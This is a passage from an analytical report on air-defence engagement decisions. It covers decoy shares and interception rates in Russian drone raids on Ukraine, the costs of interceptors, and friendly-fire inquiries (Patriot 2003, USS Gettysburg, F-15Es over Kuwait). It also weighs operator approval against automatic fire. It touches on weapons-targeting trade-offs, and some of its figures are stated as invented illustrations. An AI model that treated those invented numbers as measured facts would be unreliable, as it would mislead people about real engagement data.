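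Later shares come from four sources. Two are issues of Welsch's newsletter, one from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, and the other from Kyiv Dialogue, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV* (2026). The other two are the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* and Clément Molin's estimate from open sources in Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026).

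| Month | Share of decoys | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 42% | Anokhin |
| November 2025 | 38% | Anokhin |
| December 2025 | 40% | Anokhin |
| December 2025 | 38% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| February 2026 | about 37% | Kyiv Dialogue |
| April 2026 | 34% | Institute for Science and International Security |
| May 2026 | 30–40% | Militarnyi |

The figures agree well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Anokhin and Welsch both start from official Ukrainian counts. If the Air Force misjudges the split, both will be wrong.

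The monthly averages also hide large differences between nights. The table shows five attacks from December 2025 that Anokhin lists because unusually few drones hit anything. The last column gives hits as a share of the armed drones.

| Night | Drones launched | Armed drones | Decoys | Armed drones that hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 December | 653 | 300 | 54% | 20% |
| 12–13 December | 465 | 270 | 42% | 18% |
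| 13–14 December | 138 | 85 | 38% | 12% |
| 22–23 December | 635 | 400 | 37% | 10% |
| 26–27 December | 519 | 300 | 42% | 8% |

In small, targeted attacks the share of decoys can fall to 20 per cent. The odds that a drone is a decoy therefore range from about 1.2 to 1 down to 1 to 4. A crew that wanted to fire at the same probability every night that a target was not a decoy would have to change its likelihood-ratio threshold almost fivefold, and the official count comes out only after the attack.

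### Why the counts disagree

The term "decoy" refers to a type of aircraft, whatever it carries. Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said in October 2025 that decoys made up 40 per cent of Russian drones and that they can carry explosives, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. Others carry reconnaissance equipment. Russia has also fitted mock-up air-to-air missiles to some Shaheds to mislead Ukrainian defences, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister told Kyiv Post in *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. A Gerbera decoy with a small charge can do some damage, so a crew that treated all decoys as harmless would set its engagement threshold too high.

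Because nobody can inspect every wreck, the Ukrainian Air Force presumably relies partly on how drones looked and flew to tell decoys from attack drones. Decoys are built to imitate attack drones, so its count of decoys may be too low on nights when the decoys were most convincing.

The interception rates differ even more. In Anokhin's table, hits and interceptions add up to launches in every month, so any drone without a recorded hit counts as stopped. He counts 886 hits for December 2025, while the Konrad Adenauer Foundation counts 987 drones that the defence failed to intercept. The other 101 drones probably got past the defence without a recorded hit. A similar gap appears in April 2026, when 722 drones got past the defence and 595 targets were hit, according to another issue from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026).

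CSIS and Anokhin both count about 44,000 drone launches in the first ten months of 2025. CSIS reports that 64 per cent of the drones were destroyed, while Anokhin's table gives 87 per cent as intercepted, a difference of about 10,000 drones. CSIS's figure probably leaves out drones that Ukraine diverted by jamming or that crashed on their own.

The hit rate also depends on whether decoys are counted among the drones launched. Anokhin's hits for December were 17 per cent of all drones launched but 29 per cent of the armed ones. Adding decoys can lower the first figure even if the same number of armed drones get through. A rising interception rate may therefore mean only that Russia sent more decoys.

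### How a cheap interceptor changes the threshold

A PAC-3 missile for the American Patriot system costs $5 million and a Shahed drone costs $100,000, according to UNITED24 Media, a state-backed Ukrainian outlet. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the cost of a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000 and that of a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000.

Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones, which cost a fraction as much as the cheapest air-defence missile and first brought down a Russian drone in May 2025, according to *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. By May 2026 interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 drones, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Guns, jets and helicopters also bring down drones.

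Makers are vaguer about prices than about speeds. BlueBird Tech, a Ukrainian company, told a trade newspaper that its planned interceptor must cost less than the targets it destroys (Adamowski 2026, *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones*). An interceptor that met this design goal against even the cheapest Shahed would cost less than $50,000.

We can work through an example using those two prices and three invented figures. Suppose an armed drone that gets through does $10 million of damage, mistakenly engaging a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad, and either weapon hits 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the crew can replace any interceptor at its purchase price, so keeping one is worth that price. The rule from the section on limited interceptors gives these thresholds for the probability that the object is an armed drone.

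| | Patriot missile | Interceptor drone |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Threshold if the alternative is a decoy | 0.625 | 0.006 |
| Threshold if the alternative is a friendly aircraft | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Using the cheaper weapon lowers the decoy threshold by a factor of 100. The friendly-aircraft threshold drops only to 0.90, the minimum set by the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft.

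The interceptor's price also determines how much the share of decoys matters. If the sensors can't tell armed drones from decoys, the probability that a drone is armed is the share of armed drones in the raid. A Patriot crew should then hold fire on a night like 5–6 December, when 46 per cent of the drones were armed, and fire in a small raid where 80 per cent are. A crew with interceptor drones should fire in both cases, so it hardly needs to know the share of decoys.

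A crew deciding whether to fire has to compare the cost of the interceptor with the damage it expects to prevent, regardless of the target's price. The difference in price between interceptor and target matters for which side runs out of money first. A crew that spends $50,000 to stop a $3,000 Gerbera has spent more than the attacker, and people often cite such comparisons as proof that the defence is losing, but they don't show whether the shot was worth taking.

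A saved interceptor is worth at least its purchase price, and it can be worth more because Ukraine can't simply buy another PAC-3 whenever it fires one. Ukraine intercepted 17 per cent of ballistic missiles in April 2026, down from an average of 37 per cent in the first quarter, and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation considers shortages of interceptors such as the PAC-3 the likely cause. If a saved PAC-3 would later stop a ballistic missile that would do $20 million of damage, keeping it is worth $16 million. Firing it at a drone averts at most $8 million of damage, so in this example the crew should never use it on drones, even if it is certain that they are armed.

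Interceptor drones can be scarce even if each one is cheap. RUSI describes a race to find crews for the interception teams, and interceptor drones took down 150 of the 800 drones in one salvo in September 2025. When crews can launch only a limited number in a night, the threshold for engaging possible decoys rises again, as it does with any limited stock.

### Faster drones

Russia has since moved to jet-powered drones that most of the cheap interceptors can't catch. Ukraine recorded 180 of them in all of 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests Four Interceptors to Counter Jet-Powered Geran Drones* (2026). Harasym and colleagues count about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. The number reached about 2,800 in August (UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*).

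Counts differ even on this sharp rise. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026), which covers July, reports that Russia had so far used the jet-powered models only sporadically. Yet 1,500 would be almost a third of the 4,861 long-range drones it counted that month.

Ukraine intercepted about 55 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones in September. On 6 December Mykhailo Drapatyi, the commander-in-chief, put the rate at 80 per cent or more, compared with 95 to 100 per cent for ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The General Staff reported lower rates for a week in late November, 77 per cent for jet-powered drones and 91 per cent for all other drones (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). The first rate covers drones that Ukraine shot down,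 and the second covers drones that it "neutralized", a word that normally includes jamming.

The rate also varies from night to night, as does the mix of drones. Jet-powered drones made up 46 of 130 on 7 October (Vivdych, *Fewer targets, more waves*) and 52 of 77 on 2 December (Vivdych, *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*). On the second night Ukraine stopped 34 of the 52 jet-powered drones and 23 of the 25 others, going by the totals in УНН's *рф атакувала Україну 77 дронами, більшість реактивні* (2026). If all the jet-powered drones were armed, decoys made up at most a third of that attack. In September 2026 the Air Force was still describing attacks that combined decoys with Shaheds and jet-powered drones, Ukrinform reported.

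Jet-powered drones have reversed some of the gains Ukraine made with cheap interceptors. F-16 fighters account for 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones that Ukraine shoots down, and Drapatyi says air-to-air missiles for the F-16s are in short supply.

Makers promise faster interceptors. General Cherry is developing one with a top speed of about 450 kilometres an hour, and Grim Tech is aiming for 500 to 700. Militarnyi gives the Geran-4, one of the newer jet models, a cruising speed of 350 to 500, so General Cherry's interceptor might not catch the fastest Geran-4s from behind. A Grim Tech manager also put the interception rate against older drones at around 90 per cent. The interceptor figures are all makers' claims, and the interception rate gives little indication of how many interceptors each success took. In August the defence minister, Yevhen Khmara, said that Ukraine had four interceptors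 that could potentially shoot down jet-powered drones, but still had to improve them and scale up production to thousands.

### Automation

In June 2026 the Greek defence site OnAlert reported that Ukraine had developed a system that automates 95 per cent of the interception process (*Drones vs AI*, 2026). The report is second-hand and the figure's original source is untraced, so the figure deserves no more weight than a manufacturer's claim.

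Even if the figure is right, it is unclear what it is a percentage of. It could be the share of steps that a computer carries out or the share of interceptions that needed no human help. A system might find the target, launch and steer by itself but leave a person to decide whether to fire. That decision would be a small part of the process, but it is the part that an engagement threshold governs.

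In October the Air Force spokesman said that robotic turrets had shot down jet-powered drones for the first time, according to УНН. This doesn't establish whether the turrets fired autonomously, because a turret can aim by itself and still fire only when a person orders it to. Some air-defence units have reported interception rates of around 80 per cent against jet-powered drones, but restrictions on American satellite services exposed how much the units rely on technology that Ukraine doesn't control (Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026)).

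### What the totals leave open

Nobody can work out from these totals how sure Ukrainian crews were when they fired. That would require the score each object received, the threshold in force at the time and the object's true identity. Of these, only the identities are public, and only as rough totals for a whole night.

The totals don't give the rate of misclassified decoys either. If every hit in December 2025 came from an armed drone, Ukraine stopped 2,179 armed drones, and the other 2,066 "interceptions", nearly half, were decoys. Crews may have mistaken most of these decoys for Shaheds, which would mean a poor classifier. They may have recognized them and shot them down anyway because interceptors were cheap, which would mean a sensible low threshold. Or they may have ignored many decoys that then crashed or fell to jamming, which would mean a good classifier. The published numbers would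 be the same in each case.

The hardest question is what would have happened under another engagement rule. Anokhin finds that in 2025 only about 5 per cent of drones hit a target in some of the largest attacks, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in some attacks of 100 to 200 drones a day. Large attacks contain more decoys, but these figures don't show that decoys fail to help the attacker. The large attacks often went deep into Ukraine, while many of the successful smaller ones were probably close to the front, where drones have less far to fly. The large attacks also served to exhaust the defence before missiles arrived, so part of their effect would appear in the missile figures.

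The five December nights in the table suggest the opposite, because the largest share of armed drones got through on the night with the largest share of decoys. But five nights are far too few to support a conclusion, and Anokhin chose them for their low hit rates. Measuring the effect of a threshold would require comparing similar attacks on similar targets under different thresholds, and no commander can be expected to vary a city's defenses for an experiment.

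The people who report the numbers also have a stake in them. Ukraine wants its allies to send more interceptors, and it has begun to offer units five times the reward points for downing jet-powered drones, according to a headline in the Kyiv Independent. Points for kills give crews a reason to fire at doubtful objects and to record a doubtful kill as a jet. The nightly totals also count only Russian drones, so they would not include a shot at a friendly aircraft.

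## Friendly-fire inquiries and the role of the operator

A friendly-fire inquiry covers one mistaken engagement in detail, whereas Ukraine's nightly totals cover thousands of shots with almost no explanation of individual ones. Investigators know what the target was, can often examine the wreckage, and can question the people who fired.

### A Tornado taken for a missile

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews' main job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

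The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the first of two losses. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery tracked it, and the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the track by IFF, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

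The computer used fixed criteria programmed by engineers, including the flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply, rather than a learned classifier. The engineers had based these on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them "very broad", and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

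Broad classification criteria work like a low threshold. More friendly aircraft meet them, so a match is weaker evidence of a threat. The board concluded that an IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The Tornado's safety therefore depended heavily on one device, its IFF transponder.

The aircraft's IFF transponder had a fault. Ground crew found it working before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The board thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and some power failures did not show up in the cockpit. If the airmen had known about the fault, they could have followed a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF. The battery could not try a second, unencrypted IFF mode because nobody had loaded the codes, though this would have helped only if the fault had left that mode working.

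The crew knew little about the surrounding airspace. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board considered that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if it had known more about the airspace. The Cove, an Australian Army website, adds that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other had a working IFF. If the crew had known this, it would have had good reason to doubt the symbol on its screen.

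Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British board put it at about one minute, and thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army Research Laboratory's study of the 2003 losses, gives less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The difference matters because a crew can take a second look in a minute but hardly in 10 seconds.

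The crew followed its rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators also concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures. The British board criticised the rules because they allowed a crew to fire on a classification that a friendly aircraft could easily trigger.

### An F/A-18 and a false missile track

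After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted another check before each shot. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

In April a ballistic missile appeared on the screens. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. The director either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired, and its interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

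Hawley writes that interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track, and that when the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, it found the F/A-18 instead. The official summaries are less specific. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and Hawley also called the error a misclassification in a 2007 study.

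The two versions call for different remedies. If the system misclassified the F/A-18, better criteria or a stricter threshold might have saved it. If the track was false, the system never assessed the F/A-18. An IFF query would not have helped, because neither a false track nor a real missile would have replied. The best protection would have been a second radar, free of the interference, which should have shown nothing at the track's location.

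The standby arrangement failed because a single action both readied the system and authorized it to fire, so an operator who wanted only to ready it also authorized firing without knowing it.

### Two mistakes in eleven shots

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days of war. It also counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles, of which it judged eight successful and the ninth probably successful. US Patriot units made only 11 engagements in all, as Hawley notes, and two of them caused friendly losses, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistaken. Measured against sorties, the friendly losses look much rarer, at about one in 20,000.

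Both figures are correct, and the base rate explains the difference between them. There were about 4,600 friendly sorties for each enemy missile (the Defense Science Board rounds this to 4,000). If the system engages every missile and one friendly sortie in 20,500, an engagement has a likelihood ratio of 20,500, far stronger evidence than any of Ralston's invented sensors could give. Dividing this by 4,600 gives odds of only about 4.5 to 1 that the target is an enemy, a probability of 82 per cent.

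With the same traffic, the system could engage only one friendly sortie in about 450,000 if mistakes were to stay at 1 per cent of all engagements. If 900 missiles had arrived instead of nine, the actual error rate would have met that limit, since two mistakes would have been 0.2 per cent of the engagements. The Defense Science Board similarly said that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for airspace with many friendly aircraft.

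Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If mistakes happen independently, two in 41,000 sorties is consistent with a true rate from about one in 6,000 to one in 170,000. Many sorties also never came near a Patriot, while others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of error per observation could lead to a loss.

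Of the eleven shots, ten were at targets the screen showed as ballistic missiles, and nine of those were real. The other was at a target shown as an anti-radiation missile, but that target was the Tornado. The rule for ballistic missiles was worthwhile if engaging a friend was less than nine times as bad as letting a missile through, which many commanders would accept when the missiles might carry chemical warheads. The crew could not have known in advance that the only engagement under the rule for anti-radiation missiles would be a mistake, but the planners could have asked how many such missiles Iraq was likely to fire.

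The Defense Science Board criticized identification friend or foe (IFF) more harshly than the software. It found that the encrypted mode, Mode IV, had "performed very poorly", as in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the problem. Pilots also made identification errors. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that the aircrew mistook for an enemy one.

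### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second missed by one or two plane-lengths. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

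The Navy published its investigation a year later, in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles like those Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing at the group. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports several equipment faults. The ship's IFF had failed on and off, sometimes showing old data, and the people on watch did not know. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. A radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems, and the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land.

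The people involved also lacked information unrelated to sensors. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning that day's strikes and had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Houthis had responded faster than expected, so the carrier group had reassigned some of the strike aircraft to its own defense, which surprised the cruiser's captain.

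At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the display had shown as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer directing the battle did not order a halt for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so even a prompt order would have had little chance of stopping the second, though it would have mattered more if the cruiser had gone on to fire at the third jet.

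Investigators put most of the blame on the captain. His decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also found that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the practice of crew members challenging a doubtful decision.

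A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet, which weakens the case for treating the shooting as one captain's misjudgement. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that the Gettysburg and many other ships use.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026 local time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the US Congress's research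 service also lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

The rest comes from unnamed sources or interested parties. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people who knew of the initial reports, said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three jets. The War Zone could not confirm this account in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the same account, according to Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, but the magazine and the Journal may have relied on the same early findings. In June, pilots on Iranian state television claimed that their low-level raid had caused the confusion. Binnie (2026) reports their claim in *Iran conflict 2026* and describes the single-fighter account as uncorroborated.

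No inquiry into the cause seems to be public. In December 2026, *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) still described the losses as "apparent friendly fire". Nine months without published findings is not unusual. The Navy took almost a year to publish the Gettysburg findings, and the US military took more than 20 months to release its report on the 2003 F/A-18, according to a Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database.

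If one fighter pilot did fire all three missiles, we can learn little from the incident about the thresholds of ground-based interceptors. It would also count as one misidentification rather than three, because a pilot who mistakes a formation for the enemy will probably misidentify every aircraft in it. The loss of a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 may also reveal little about ground-based interceptors, because CENTCOM's preliminary finding is that another US aircraft had targeted it, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

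### Which part failed

The table separates the kinds of failure that investigators or witnesses have reported.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | F/A-18, 2024 | F-15Es, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Fixed criteria too broad | Misclassified aircraft or false track | Jets taken for cruise missiles | Not public |
| IFF | Aircraft's device faulty, one set of codes not loaded | Role unclear | Ship's system faulty, watch unaware | Not public |
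| Communication | Battery without its own data link | Order to get ready led to firing | Link 16 outages, poor planning, late halt | Not public |
| Decision to fire | Crew, within its rules | Automatic, after a person's order | Captain, against the evidence | Reportedly one fighter pilot |

None of the published findings attributes an incident to a learned classifier. The Patriot's criteria were fixed rules, and the public accounts of the Gettysburg describe faulty software and poor judgement but do not mention a trained network. These cases are therefore not evidence that neural networks confuse friends with enemies. They are still relevant to anyone planning to use one, because a better classifier would face the same broken transponders and missing flight plans.

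The inquiries' most consistent finding is trouble with IFF, and in the two best-documented cases the people who most needed to know about the fault did not. In Ralston's invented figures, a missing reply has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 when IFF works normally. If the ship's own equipment has failed and gets no replies from anyone, the ratio is 1. An operator who doesn't know about the failure will wrongly count silence as evidence of an enemy.

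### Errors that nobody investigates

Inquiries are good at finding how failures happen. The British board revealed that a power failure in a Tornado's IFF might not show in the cockpit, and the Royal Air Force responded by ordering a warning light for every kind of failure. But the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the 2003 incidents, and its full report is secret.

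An inquiry begins only after a loss, so it cannot show how often a mechanism causes one. If one in 100 of the 41,000 sorties in 2003 flew with a dead transponder, and a Patriot shot down one of those 410, the risk of flying without IFF was one in 410. If only one in 1,000 had a dead transponder, the risk was one in 41. The Tornado inquiry's findings would be the same either way. Crews may also have rejected wrong recommendations many times. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with the automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, but nobody seems to have published a count.

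An inquiry also cannot count the threats that a stricter rule would have let through. After the F/A-18 loss, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controllers. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get that approval. By luck, no more missiles came, so the stricter rule did no harm. If it had applied from the first day, some of the nine missiles that the Patriots engaged might have landed on troops, and an inquiry into the resulting deaths would probably have recommended faster firing.

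Knowing the outcome can also distort judgements of blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He has a stake in the question because he warned about overreliance on automation in a 1992 paper, and the losses seemed to prove him right. But the Defense Science Board independently criticised the same habit of trusting the software.

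### Human approval as a second check

Requiring a person to approve each shot is like adding another sensor, because it helps only if the person is more likely to approve shots at threats than shots at harmless objects. Suppose the software's recommendations are right nine times in 11, as the Patriot engagements of 2003 were, and the operator approves 95 per cent of the correct ones. The value of the approval then depends on how many of the wrong ones the operator also approves.

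| Wrong recommendations approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Share of shots that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 2% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 10% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 17% |

Without an operator, the share is 18 per cent. The operator in the last row barely reduces it and prevents the interception of one real threat in 20, so without that operator the system would be almost as safe and would miss fewer threats.

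Hawley's studies suggest that the Patriot crews of 2003 were poorly prepared to catch the software's errors. The Army taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the operators' training did not cover this. Designers had assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, and nobody had tested whether they could. Training was mostly rote drills, and the Army often gave key positions to inexperienced people. An Army board concluded that crews with so little training should not be in charge of such a deadly weapon.

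Psychologists call unwarranted reliance on a machine's recommendations automation bias. Long periods of watching when nothing happens make it worse. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the operators' job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

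His evidence is qualitative. His team read the inquiry files, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train, but did not measure how often operators approved wrong recommendations, so the percentages in the table are still invented. The Gettysburg case supports him only in part. Investigators found overreliance on technology there too, but the captain had also lost track of where friendly aircraft were, which could have happened without automation.

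Operators need independent evidence as much as they need vigilance. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the reasons the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile. An operator who then treats the missing reply as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice. With Ralston's figure, this would turn a ratio of 2.25 into about 5. The Patriot crew needed evidence that the computer lacked, such as the flight schedule or the position of the other jet, but had no data link to supply it.

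### Automatic and manual modes

The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. The Patriot works lower down, among airliners and returning jets. When the Army first fielded it, crews were instructed not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for a person to manage each step.

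Crews now usually authorise each shot at an aircraft by hand and use the automatic mode mainly against ballistic missiles. They do this because most aircraft in the area are friendly and a crew can often wait for another look, whereas ballistic missiles are fast and few friendly aircraft fly like them. But this division protects aircraft only if the system sorts the tracks correctly. It failed to do so with the F/A-18, which was shot down under the rule for ballistic missiles.

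The case for automatic fire is strongest in a mass attack. If 30 missiles arrive within a minute and a crew needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, the crew can approve only six, and the other 24 get through. At the 2003 error rate of one friendly sortie in 20,500, leaving the system in automatic for that minute would put the few friendly aircraft nearby at very little risk. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that such attacks require near-autonomous operation, and warns that operators who trust the automation too little can also cause failures. Ukrainian commanders such as Colonel Saienko also argue for automatic fire against jet-powered drones.

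When no missiles are coming, the argument for automatic mode reverses, because the mode prevents no losses but can still cause mistaken engagements. The coalition flew nearly 1,400 sorties a day in 2003, and at that volume the same error rate gives a mistaken engagement about every 15 days.

A system could run in semi-automatic mode by default and switch to automatic when a mass attack begins. The switch can itself cause errors, as the F/A-18 case shows, because somebody has to know which mode every battery is in. An attacker could also trigger it with cheap decoys and count on the defence to fire at whatever else is in the air. Friendly aircraft would be in most danger just after the switch. A sensible precaution would be to keep the strict limit on engaging friends in both modes, so that the switch changes only who approves a shot once that limit is met.

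After 2003 the Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. The Army added a layer of oversight to engagement decisions, and it now trains operators to study incidents like those of 2003 and to query the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new Patriot software. In 2017 he wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script, and that the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot.

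US policy allows both modes. The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or saturating attacks are also exempt from the directive's special senior review. The counter-drone task force's 2026 handbook is stricter because it leaves the choice of targets to people.

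Neither formula specifies how good the human judgement has to be. Hawley makes the same complaint about an older phrase, "positive human control", which he says nobody ever clearly defined and which often meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The military could test operators' judgement by planting false tracks in exercises and recording how many they approve. If a crew approved 10 out of 100, its true rate of approving false tracks would probably be between 5 and 18 per cent, and its approval would be real evidence that a track was genuine. A crew that approved 90 would need retraining, or another source of information, before its approval could count as a safeguard.
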